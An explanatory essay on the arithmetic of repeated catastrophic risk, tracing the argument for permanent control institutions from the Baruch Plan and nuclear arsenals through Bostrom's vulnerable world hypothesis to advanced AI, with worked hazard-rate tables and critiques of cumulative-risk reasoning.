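# Repeated catastrophic risk and the case for permanent institutions: the arithmetic of hazard rates

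## The argument from repeated risk to permanent institutions

Repeated catastrophic risk is the risk of keeping a dangerous technology year after year. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example. A nuclear war may be unlikely in any one year, but a small chance taken often enough becomes a large one. Since 1945 a number of writers have argued that if the danger never goes away, whatever controls it must be permanent too, so humanity needs an institution with power over the technology and no end date. They first made this argument about the atomic bomb. The same reasoning now applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the institution would be a permanent global authority over who may build the most powerful systems and on what terms.

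The arithmetic behind the argument takes a few lines, and nobody seriously disputes it. The steps from the arithmetic to a permanent institution are more open to dispute, because each one adds a claim about how the world works.

### The compounding formula

Suppose someone rolls a die once a year, and something terrible happens on a six. The chance of getting through one year is 5/6. The chance of getting through two is 5/6 × 5/6, about 69%, because both rolls have to go well. Although the risk is the same on every roll, the chance of getting through them all falls to 48% after four years and 16% after ten.

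Now write p for the chance of catastrophe in a year. If p is the same every year, the chance of getting through n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. However small p is, so long as it stays the same and is above zero, the first quantity shrinks towards zero as n grows. People who say that a constant risk makes disaster certain in the long run mean exactly this.

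If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, the average wait for it is 1/p years. To see why, call the average wait W. One year always passes. With probability p the wait is then over, and with probability 1 − p there are still W years to go on average. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. That is six years for the die and a hundred years for a risk of 1% a year. The catastrophe will probably come sooner than the average, though. At 1% a year, the chance of having escaped it drops below one half at year 69, and a minority of very long waits pulls the average up to 100.

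| Chance of catastrophe per year | Average wait | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.18% (one in six per century) | about 550 years | 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 100 years | 63% | over 99.99% |

The third row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, calculated the 84% by assuming that every later century is just as dangerous. Ord does not predict that the risk will stay constant, and Jebari and Adler count him among the writers who expect it to fall. The other rows are calculated from the formula.

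Statisticians call p the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened yet. That condition matters. A newborn's chance of dying at age ninety is fairly small, while a ninety-year-old's chance of dying this year is much larger, and only the second is a hazard rate. A constant hazard stays the same in every period, so the average remaining wait doesn't depend on how long it has been without a catastrophe. At 1% a year, it is still a hundred years after eighty quiet ones.

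The survival probability is the chance of getting through a stated period without catastrophe. If the hazard changes from year to year, the survival probability is the product of (1 − hazard) for each year. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the yearly hazards. It is not a probability, because it can exceed 1. Ten rolls of the die, for example, bring it to 10/6, or about 1.67. When the yearly hazards are small, the survival probability is close to e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1% for a hundred years and a hazard of 0.1% for a thousand both give H = 1, and so a probability of catastrophe of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This is why 63% appears twice in the table. If a constant hazard is cut tenfold, it takes about ten times as long to reach the same probability of catastrophe. That probability approaches 100% over time unless the hazard keeps falling fast enough for the cumulative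 hazard to level off.

Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Lowering it to a steady 1% per century would not be enough, because the average wait for a catastrophe would be 10,000 years, which is short compared with the millions of years humanity hopes to last.

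### Baruch, Burnham and Snow

The reasoning is much older than the present debate about AI. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the Authority own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, starting with the uranium and thorium in the ground. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Nations that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no great power could veto.

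Baruch rested his case on a blunt premise rather than yearly probabilities: "The terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them." He also argued against ever relaxing the controls, because a nation that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. With so little warning, a break in enforcement of even a year or two could be fatal. His speech laid out stages for the Authority to take up its powers but none for giving them up. The Authority would therefore have been a permanent institution in the sense used here, one meant to enforce limits on a technology indefinitely, with no condition under which enforcement would end.

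The Baruch Plan never took effect. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls it a revolutionary plan that failed. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

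The American political writer James Burnham put the choice more starkly in 1947. Jebari and Adler summarise him as arguing that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly on them. He reasoned that two armed rivals would each have to suppose that the other might strike first, and so would each want to strike before that happened. Burnham wanted the United States to hold the monopoly, but he thought it could do so for no more than a few years, as a reviewer pointed out in Commentary's *The Communist Conspiracy*. Nor did he believe that his programme would bring the hazard to zero. A review in The Spectator (1947) quotes him as saying that nothing could make it certain that atomic weapons would not some day wipe out mankind.

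Burnham expected the matter to reach a crisis within a few decades. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing a bomb in 1949, but neither of the outcomes he described followed. According to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, nine states had nuclear weapons by 2019, and nobody had used one in war since Nagasaki.

The English novelist C. P. Snow, a former scientist and civil servant, came closest to the modern form of the argument. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address to scientists, he argued that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode through accident, folly or madness, and that the motive hardly matters because this is a statistical fact. He predicted that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

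In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling said that Snow had called thermonuclear warfare within the decade a "mathematical certainty". Snow's printed address does not contain that phrase. In it, Snow predicted that bombs would go off, whether by accident or in war, if there was no agreement to stop nuclear tests and the arms race spread to more countries. This condition was only partly met. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, but the arms race went on and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

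Still, 1970 passed without a nuclear detonation in war. Suppose Snow's "certainty" meant a 99% chance within ten years. With a constant hazard, that requires a hazard rate of about 37% a year. The chance of no detonation in the 45 years between Snow's address and Schelling's lecture would then have been one in a billion. At 1% a year, it would have been 64%. The quiet decades are therefore strong evidence against a hazard anywhere near as high as Snow's confidence required, at least in the world as it turned out, but they are compatible with much lower hazards. They are not evidence against compounding, which is a matter of arithmetic. Snow either overestimated the annual hazard or wrongly assumed that it would stay constant.

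Snow started from a similar premise to Baruch and Burnham but proposed a different remedy. Baruch wanted an authority that owned the nuclear plants, and Burnham wanted an empire. Snow asked for a restriction of nuclear armaments that would begin, "just as a token", with an agreement on nuclear tests, and he admitted that this carried its own risks.

### The argument in numbered steps

The modern version of the argument runs like this:

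1. The technology carries some chance of catastrophe in every year that people have it or could rebuild it.
2. Its hazard rate does not fall by itself.
3. Only enforcement lowers the hazard rate.
4. Enforcement must last as long as the danger does.
5. Therefore enforcement must be permanent.

The conclusion follows if the second and third premises are read strongly. If nothing except enforcement ever lowers the hazard, the underlying danger never ends, so by the fourth premise enforcement must never end either. But a single exception defeats the argument, because if the hazard can fall to zero for some other reason in a hundred years, the fourth premise requires only a hundred years of enforcement.

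Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn that may contain one fatal to its inventors. He argues that a vulnerability ends when people can afford a technology that prevents the damage, or when they lose the ability to cause it. If no protective technology is possible and nobody loses the knowledge, the world is "permanently vulnerable". He thinks that, in general, stabilising a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance than exist now. He considers it an open question whether our world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not.

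Advanced AI has become the present case for several reasons. Jebari and Adler name Ord and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström among the thinkers who regard it as the largest extinction risk. They trace much of the danger to rivalry between great powers, which rewards speed over safety, a problem Baruch also faced. Controlling the materials looks harder this time. Baruch called tight control of raw materials the keystone of his plan, since nobody can make a bomb without uranium or thorium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips on which companies train their systems, but a finished system is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can easily copy. The first premise also seems to fit, because developers keep building stronger systems and there is no obvious year in which the repeated risk would end.

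But the first premise is less secure for AI than for bombs. An arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists. With AI, the greatest danger might instead come in a single period, when people first build systems able to outmanoeuvre them. If so, humanity faces the risk once, or a handful of times, and the table above does not apply. Someone who thinks this can accept the rest of the argument and still see no need for a permanent authority.

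There is a different reason to doubt the second premise. Jebari and Adler defend the time of perils hypothesis, that extinction risk is unusually high for a few centuries and then falls permanently to a very low level. They admit that its supporters have seldom argued for the drop. Their own argument for the drop relies on some form of world governance, so it does not easily support the view that we can do without such governance.

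Schelling's lecture is the best evidence against the third premise. He credits much of the long nuclear peace to a taboo, a shared sense that nuclear weapons are different in kind. No authority enforces this taboo on the great powers, yet it seems to have grown stronger over time. In 1953 Secretary of State Dulles complained about it and looked for ways to remove it. In 1964 President Johnson said that nineteen years without nuclear use had made any first use a political decision of the highest order. Later the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan, and as far as Schelling could tell, nobody even publicly discussed using the bomb to avoid it. If each year without nuclear use makes the next a little safer, then the hazard rate is falling for reasons other than inspection. The armies of the Second World War also left their poison gas unused, which is hard to reconcile with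 Baruch's remark about terror.

Schelling was cautious about how far the taboo could be relied on. He credited good fortune as well as achievement, warned that some present or future owners of the bomb may not share the inhibition, and said that nobody knows whether the tradition could have recovered once broken. A defender of the third premise can add that fear of retaliation also discouraged nuclear use throughout this period, though it explains less in the case of Afghanistan, which had no nuclear weapons with which to answer a Soviet strike. A fair reading is that something other than enforcement has lowered one hazard for several decades. Whether it could lower a hazard permanently is a much harder question, and AI has had no event like Hiroshima that could start a taboo.

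The fourth premise is a truism for a danger that returns as soon as inspections end. It is no longer a truism if enforcement can have lasting effects, for instance by keeping the hazard low while others develop the protective technology that Bostrom has in mind. An institution of that sort could close once the technology was in place.

The argument also concludes that safety requires permanent institutions but leaves open whether safety justifies their drawbacks, a gap its supporters discuss too rarely. Bostrom does address it. He sets his threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade, to identify when a danger is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. Even if permanence is necessary for safety, it is not sufficient. A permanent authority that cut the hazard from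 1% a year to 0.1% would have achieved a great deal, but the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would still be 63%.

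## When falling risk makes ruin avoidable

A steady 0.1% a year still ends in catastrophe, but a hazard that falls fast enough leaves humanity some chance of never suffering one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the condition in one line. The long-run survival probability is

S = e^(−H)

where H is the cumulative hazard over all future time. If H is finite, S is above zero. If H grows without limit, S is zero.

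The formula is exact when the danger acts continuously, and yearly steps need only a small correction. The chance of surviving a year with hazard h is 1 − h, which is always slightly less than e^(−h). Multiplying the years together therefore gives a survival probability below e^(−H), which falls to zero if H grows without limit. If no year's hazard exceeds 1%, 1 − h is also always more than e^(−1.006h), so a cumulative hazard of 1 gives a survival probability between 36.5% and 36.8%. The correction is a fraction of a percentage point and never changes whether survival is possible.

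The hazard therefore has to fall towards zero. If it stays above some positive floor, each year adds at least that much to H, which eventually passes any limit. But H can grow without limit even if the hazard falls towards zero.

### Four falling hazards

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and then falls in one of four ways. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

- Steady cut: each year's hazard is 5% lower than the last, so it runs 1%, 0.95%, 0.9025% and so on.
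- Fast fade: the hazard in year t is 100/(100 + t)².
- Slow fade: the hazard in year t is 1/(100 + t).
- Stall: the first cut is 5%, but every later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the cuts run 5%, 4.5%, 4.05% and so on.

| Path | Hazard after 100 years | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 900 | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cut | 0.006% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
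| Fast fade | 0.25% | 61% | 41% | 37% |
| Slow fade | 0.5% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Stall | 0.6% | 53% | 0.4% | 0 |

Suppose the annual hazard starts at 0.01 and falls by 5% each year. The total hazard over all years, H, is this year's 0.01 plus the sum of all later years, which is 95% of H. So H = 0.01 + 0.95H, which gives H = 0.2 and a probability of surviving indefinitely of e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Almost all of the risk falls in the first century.

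In the fast-fading case, the total hazard remaining after year t is about 100/(100 + t). At the start this total is 1, so the probability of long-run survival is 1/e, or about 37%.

Under the slow fade, which looks similar, the total hazard grows without limit. Each of the first 100 years carries a hazard above 1/200, so together they add more than a half. Each of the next 200 years carries more than 1/400, so together they add more than another half. The 400 years after that add more than a half again, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. The probability of survival is about 100/(100 + t): 50% after 100 years, 25% after 300, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900. Catastrophe is certain eventually, but the average wait for it is infinite, because a few histories last so long that they pull the average up without limit.

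In the stalled scenario, the hazard falls to about 0.6% within a few decades and then stays almost constant. The cuts never stop, but they shrink so fast that together they remove only about 40% of the original hazard.

These paths would be hard to tell apart during the first century. At year 100 the stall is slightly ahead of the slow fade, and a century without catastrophe would be unsurprising on all four. Humanity can survive indefinitely even if the yearly cuts in the hazard keep getting smaller. On the fast fade, where this is possible, the hazard drops by about 2% in the first year, 1% a year after a century and 0.2% a year after nine centuries. Humanity can't survive indefinitely on the slow fade, where the cuts are half as large.

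If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t raised to some power, the cumulative hazard is finite when the power is greater than 1 and infinite when it is 1 or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures, which advance independently of technology, divide it by (1 + t)². With k below 1, the cumulative hazard is finite. With k between 1 and 2, the hazard still falls every year, but catastrophe is eventually certain. They use the example to show that speeding up technology without speeding up safety can reduce the survival probability from above zero to zero. The example doesn't establish whether growth and policy would make the hazard fall fast enough in practice.

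Meeting the condition makes ruin avoidable, but it doesn't necessarily make survival likely. If people spend fifty years at 1% annual risk before starting the steady cut, they add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, and the chance of long-run survival drops from 82% to 50%. Risk in the distant future determines whether long-run survival is possible, but the probability of survival can depend mostly on risk in the early decades.

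### A constant cut and a dwindling one

During the Cold War, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues modeled an annual probability of war that could be reduced each year, in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989). They found that if the annual probability falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting probability. If the annual probability does not fall, or if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability of war goes to 1.

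If the annual hazard starts at h and falls by a proportion r every year, the cumulative hazard is h/r. The eventual chance of catastrophe is at most h/r and at least 1 − e^(−h/r), so a starting hazard of 1% and an annual cut of 5% put it between 18.1% and 20%. Halving the starting hazard or doubling the annual cut halves the cumulative hazard. Without a cut, however, any starting hazard above zero makes catastrophe eventually certain, which may be why Avenhaus and colleagues stress the cut. Even with a cut, the eventual chance of catastrophe can be very close to 1. A hazard that starts at 50% a year and falls by 5% every year leaves a long-run survival probability of about one in 120,000.

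Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, points out that the 1989 analysis is entirely theoretical and would apply just as well to any ongoing probability. It therefore provides no evidence of how likely nuclear war is, but its result applies unchanged to other technologies, including AI.

Baum also describes a model with the opposite result, which the Romanian mathematician Bernard Bereanu published in the early 1980s. In the model, false alarms arrive at random, and a side launches its missiles if it can't resolve an alarm before the enemy's missiles would land. Bereanu assumed that flight times would keep getting shorter, and concluded that war would eventually come "with probability 1". Baum objects that missiles have not become much faster, that warning systems may improve, and that officers have held back when they suspected a false alarm. Bereanu's certainty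 comes from his assumption about whether the hazard rises or falls, and any claim that a catastrophe is inevitable depends on a similar assumption.

People sometimes omit the condition that the risk must not keep falling. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, cites the 1989 analysis by Avenhaus and colleagues for the claim that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given long enough. The analysis supports this only if the probability stays constant or stops falling. Elsewhere Rendall adds the missing condition, writing that catastrophe is inevitable "if nothing is done".

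The most optimistic version of the sum comes from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. The political scientist Joseph Nye quotes it in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year, and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the probability that it ever happens is 5%. The arithmetic is right, since 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Halving the risk every year from 1% would limit the total to 2%, even though the annual risk would never reach zero, which Nye reports as a complaint from campaigners for abolition.

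Steady cuts in the hazard are hard to sustain. A 20% cut every year takes the hazard from 1% to 0.1% in about ten years and to one in seven million in fifty. Few programmes of any kind improve at a fixed percentage for that long, and if an institution's effort flags, the result is closer to a hazard that has stopped falling.

### Surviving a thousand years, or a million

The probability of surviving forever can be a bad way to rank policies. A constant hazard of one in ten million a year never falls, so its long-run survival probability is zero, compared with 82% for the steady cut. Yet the constant hazard gives the better chance of survival for the first two million years, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares about the next million.

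The chance of surviving a given period depends only on the average hazard during it. A 90% chance of survival allows a cumulative hazard of about 0.105 over the whole period, because e^(−0.105) is about 0.9. At 1% a year, humanity reaches that total in ten and a half years.

| Period | Average yearly hazard that gives 90% survival | Survival at a hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 950 | 99.99% |
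| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 950,000 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 9.5 million | 32% |

The last column uses an estimate of natural extinction risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked which rates of natural extinction would make humanity's survival so far implausible. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. If the record starts instead with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance is 1 in 870,000 a year. If the rate varied over time, the same calculation limits its average.

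This method may underestimate the risk, because only a species that has survived can study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. If scientific observers arise by a single chance step, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The record becomes uninformative only if observers take a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years to appear, with almost no chance of appearing early. They find that implausible, partly because symbolic art and advanced tools appeared in some parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

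For a policy lasting centuries, this natural hazard hardly matters, because even at the bound it is several thousand times smaller than 1% a year. Over a million years, it could become the main risk. An authority that removed every danger from AI would not reduce the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and a natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year is eleven times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

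But the figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. Fossil estimates for mammals run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. A method based on genetic family trees gives 0.023, though other researchers have criticised it. Over a million years, a species would have an 83% chance of extinction at the higher rate and about a 2% chance at the lower one.

The natural rate is not necessarily a permanent floor either. Technology might one day deflect asteroids, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner deliberately leave out this possibility. They count only human-made catastrophes, so even on their most hopeful path, "survival" means lasting until something natural ends human history.

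Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the natural record covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it is not evidence that new technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI are safe. People can also make natural dangers worse, for instance if a government mistakes an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

### One century's risk and the risk over all time

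The gap between yearly and cumulative figures can mislead in another way. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which comes to more than 10¹⁶ future lives. He argued that a reduction in existential risk that sounds tiny, a millionth of one percentage point, would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that the reduction is far from tiny. To earn credit for all those future lives, a project has to raise humanity's chance of lasting the whole billion years by 10⁻⁸. That is impossible unless the chance ends up at 10⁻⁸ or more. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk r is the same in every century, then

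(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

Thorstad gives r as about 1.6 in a million, but a direct calculation gives 8 × ln 10 ÷ 10⁷, or 1.84 in a million. His figure corresponds to a survival chance of 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻⁸. The slip doesn't affect his argument, because even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the billion years requires a risk of about one in 540,000 per century, some sixty times lower than the upper bound on natural extinction risk.

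Thorstad compares this with the risk of more than 10% per century that many effective altruists believe in, and says that Bostrom's "tiny" reduction amounts to cutting that risk more than 100,000-fold. Starting from exactly 10%, the cut is about 54,000-fold. Either cut would remove nearly all of this century's risk, which is far more than a millionth of one percentage point. Thorstad calls Bostrom's figure badly misleading but not strictly false.

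His result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is the same in every century. With the steady cut, the chance of catastrophe is 18% in the first hundred years, close to Ord's one in six, but only about 0.1% in all later centuries together. If the risk were 18% in every century, humanity would have no realistic chance of lasting a million years. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the probability of long-run survival from an estimate of this century's risk alone.

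Someone who expects the danger to fall soon can therefore defend Bostrom's arithmetic. If later centuries are nearly safe, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises the chance of long-run survival by almost as much. If they stay dangerous, the same reduction adds almost nothing to the chance of surviving a billion years, because another catastrophe will destroy humanity first. Thorstad's underlying complaint is that people who make such estimates rarely state which case they assume. He also doubts that anyone can predictably change the risk in distant centuries, which is what the founders of a permanent institution would be trying to do.

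### Whether eventual ruin should count today

Nye thinks it should count for little. He objects to comparing the risk to coin flips, because one year's events change the next year's odds. Nuclear war, he argues, was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962. He also finds the time scale absurd. A 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99% after 8,000 years, he writes, but people may have more pressing concerns by then. (The correct figure is about 87%, and reaching 99% would take some 18,000 years, which strengthens his objection.) In his view, the present generation owes later ones roughly equal chances of survival, which does not require eliminating all risk. He concludes of Garwin's 5%, "We can live moral lives with that probability."

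Rendall instead wants governments and activists to emphasise the long-term inevitability of nuclear war over its low probability in the short run, because the countries that own nuclear weapons benefit now, through status and perhaps fewer conventional wars, while most of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Each generation may gain from keeping the weapons, until one suffers the war. A government that considers only its own term will always find something more urgent, and if every government does this, the problem will remain until there is a nuclear war. Focusing on the yearly risk makes it easier for each government to put the problem off.

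He has a good point about who bears the cost, but I think its force comes from the size of the hazard over the next few generations, not from inevitability. Rendall thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At one in a hundred, the chance of war within a century is 63%, which is alarming even without considering the longer run. At one in a million, it is 0.01%. War would still be inevitable in the long run, but few people would remake international politics to prevent it.

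An estimate of risk for one year is a poor guide to the distant future. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists rejects one in a million a year as too low for nuclear war, because it would imply that deterrence could work for about a million years. The article adds that major events over so long a time would change the risk, and that the estimate is meant only for the coming year.

Eventual ruin is also a poor guide to action because it doesn't distinguish bad policies from much better ones. Constant hazards of 1% a year and one in ten million a year both make ruin certain eventually, so anyone who judges policies only by long-run survival has to call them equal. Yet most people would care a good deal whether ruin came in 70 years or seven million. Similarly, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, speeding up technology cannot make catastrophe more probable if it is already inevitable.

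Eventual ruin matters when judging an institution meant to last forever. If the founders of a permanent authority defend it on the ground that any constant risk must end in disaster, they should judge the authority over the same infinite horizon. Holding the hazard at a low constant level would still end in disaster. To avoid that, the authority would have to keep lowering the hazard, or last until something else did.

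Rendall also ends up with a finite horizon. He considers the objection that his argument proves too much, because if any event with a non-zero annual probability is bound to happen, nuclear war is coming whatever anyone does. He answers that nuclear weapons may not be with us for the rest of history. Some unforeseen development could make them harmless, or people could spread safely to other planets. He recommends policies that allow enough time for this, and speaks of getting through the next few centuries. A 90% chance of getting through three centuries would require an average hazard of about 1 in 2,850 a year, roughly 28 times lower than 1%.

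## What makes a catastrophic risk recur

Reducing a hazard requires knowing why it recurs each year. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists. New inventions add risk because any one of them might turn out to be catastrophic. An existing invention becomes more dangerous as more people learn to use it. Each of these can produce a hazard of 1% a year, but an institution would have to do different work, for a different length of time, to control each one.

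### Arsenals, inventions and users

The danger from an arsenal is a state risk, meaning one that continues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. If the hazard is h a year and the condition lasts T years, the cumulative hazard is h × T and the chance of catastrophe is about 1 − e^(−hT). At 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 26% if the arsenal is kept for sixty years and 9.5% if it is scrapped after twenty. Every year of delay adds risk, so the obvious policy is to end the condition as soon as possible.

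Bostrom points out in a note that getting rid of every nuclear weapon would greatly reduce the risk but not eliminate it, since someone might build new ones. The knowledge survives, so after inspectors dismantle an arsenal, they still have to guard against a rebuild until people lose that knowledge or find a defence. He also suggests that a global authority might keep some nuclear weapons as a precaution against cheats, in which case part of the stock would be permanent.

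A transition risk comes from taking a step and does not depend on how long the step takes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. If the chance of ignition had been 1%, humanity would have run that risk once. Waiting ten years before the test would not have increased it, and physicists might have used the time to settle the question. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

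If people take n such steps, and each carries a chance s of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all is (1 − s)ⁿ. This is the compounding formula with steps in place of years. Ten steps at 2% each give an 18% chance of catastrophe, whether they take ten years or a thousand. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of growth treats new ideas as steps of this sort. Slowing invention lowers the hazard in any one year but leaves the total risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the steps safer. An institution would have to examine each invention before anyone tried it. It could close once no dangerous inventions were left, but nobody knows how many there are.

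The number of people able to use a technology matters too. If each of m actors has a chance q of causing the catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose each actor independently has a 1% chance, q, of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The annual hazard is then 4.9% with five actors, 39% with fifty and 99.3% with five hundred, even though each actor is equally careful in all three cases. To keep the hazard at 4.9% with five hundred actors, each would have to be about a hundred times safer.

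An institution facing a growing number of actors has to tighten its controls to keep the hazard constant. If the number grows by 20% a year while each actor's risk falls by 10%, the combined hazard still rises by about 8% a year while it is small. The institution can cap the number of actors by controlling materials, equipment or information. Otherwise it has to reduce each actor's risk fast enough to offset the growth in their number.

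### Bostrom's urn

All of these dangers fit Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and black ones are fatal. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

He illustrates the luck with an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the alternative history, he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop their research without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, someone would have leaked the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered it for themselves. After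 the loss of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, using informers and police raids. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. That physical fact, which nobody chose, is largely why the number of actors stayed small.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

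- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

In the formula for many actors, the residual keeps q above zero, and weak policing lets m grow as large as the technology allows. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

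He considers four possible solutions. One is to stop technological development, but he thinks a complete stop would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work.

Another is to change people's motives. Where a technology lets individuals cause mass destruction, he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause it, would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk. Nobody knows whether it would take one willing person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a technology not yet invented. Halving the residual helps only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), a halving covers about 0.3 of one range. With three to six possible ranges, halving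 makes a difference in 5% to 10% of cases, which matches his guess.

The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Police would have to be able to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global body would have to be able to make states cooperate even when they had strong incentives to defect. In Bostrom's view, neither alone is enough in every case. A state that can watch everyone within its borders may still attack its neighbours, and history suggests that strong control at home can make wars bloodier. An agreement among governments does not stop a lone biologist unless each government polices its own territory. If one release of an engineered germ could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

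Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, so repeated drawing makes catastrophe certain only if the urn is certain to contain a black ball. If the chance that it contains one were 30%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of catastrophe from this source could rise to 30% but no higher, even if people went on drawing for ever.

### How long a vulnerability stays open

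In the story of the easy bomb, the vulnerability begins when someone discovers the method and ends when people find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the bomb. Bostrom adds that losing the knowledge might not be enough, because a civilisation that had forgotten how to make bombs could still have a stockpile of old ones. He allows that there may be no possible defence against real nuclear weapons, which would make that vulnerability permanent unless people lose the technology.

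He does not say how long stabilisation would have to last, but some of his remarks suggest a short period. When a dangerous biological technique is new and only specialists can use it, screening the staff of a few laboratories might give several years to prepare something more lasting. He writes that delaying a discovery by a month could be important if the discovery would bring a significant risk every month until defences were ready. This is a state risk that ends once the defences are built, so the formula h × T applies, where T is the time it takes to build them.

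Some of his other remarks suggest a longer period. He doubts that favouring protective research would be enough where attack keeps its advantage even after technology has matured. He also imagines that the leaders of the atomic bomb project had known of a 1% risk of igniting the atmosphere, which ten more years of study could resolve. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait that long. In a note he adds, "And if 10 years, why not permanently."

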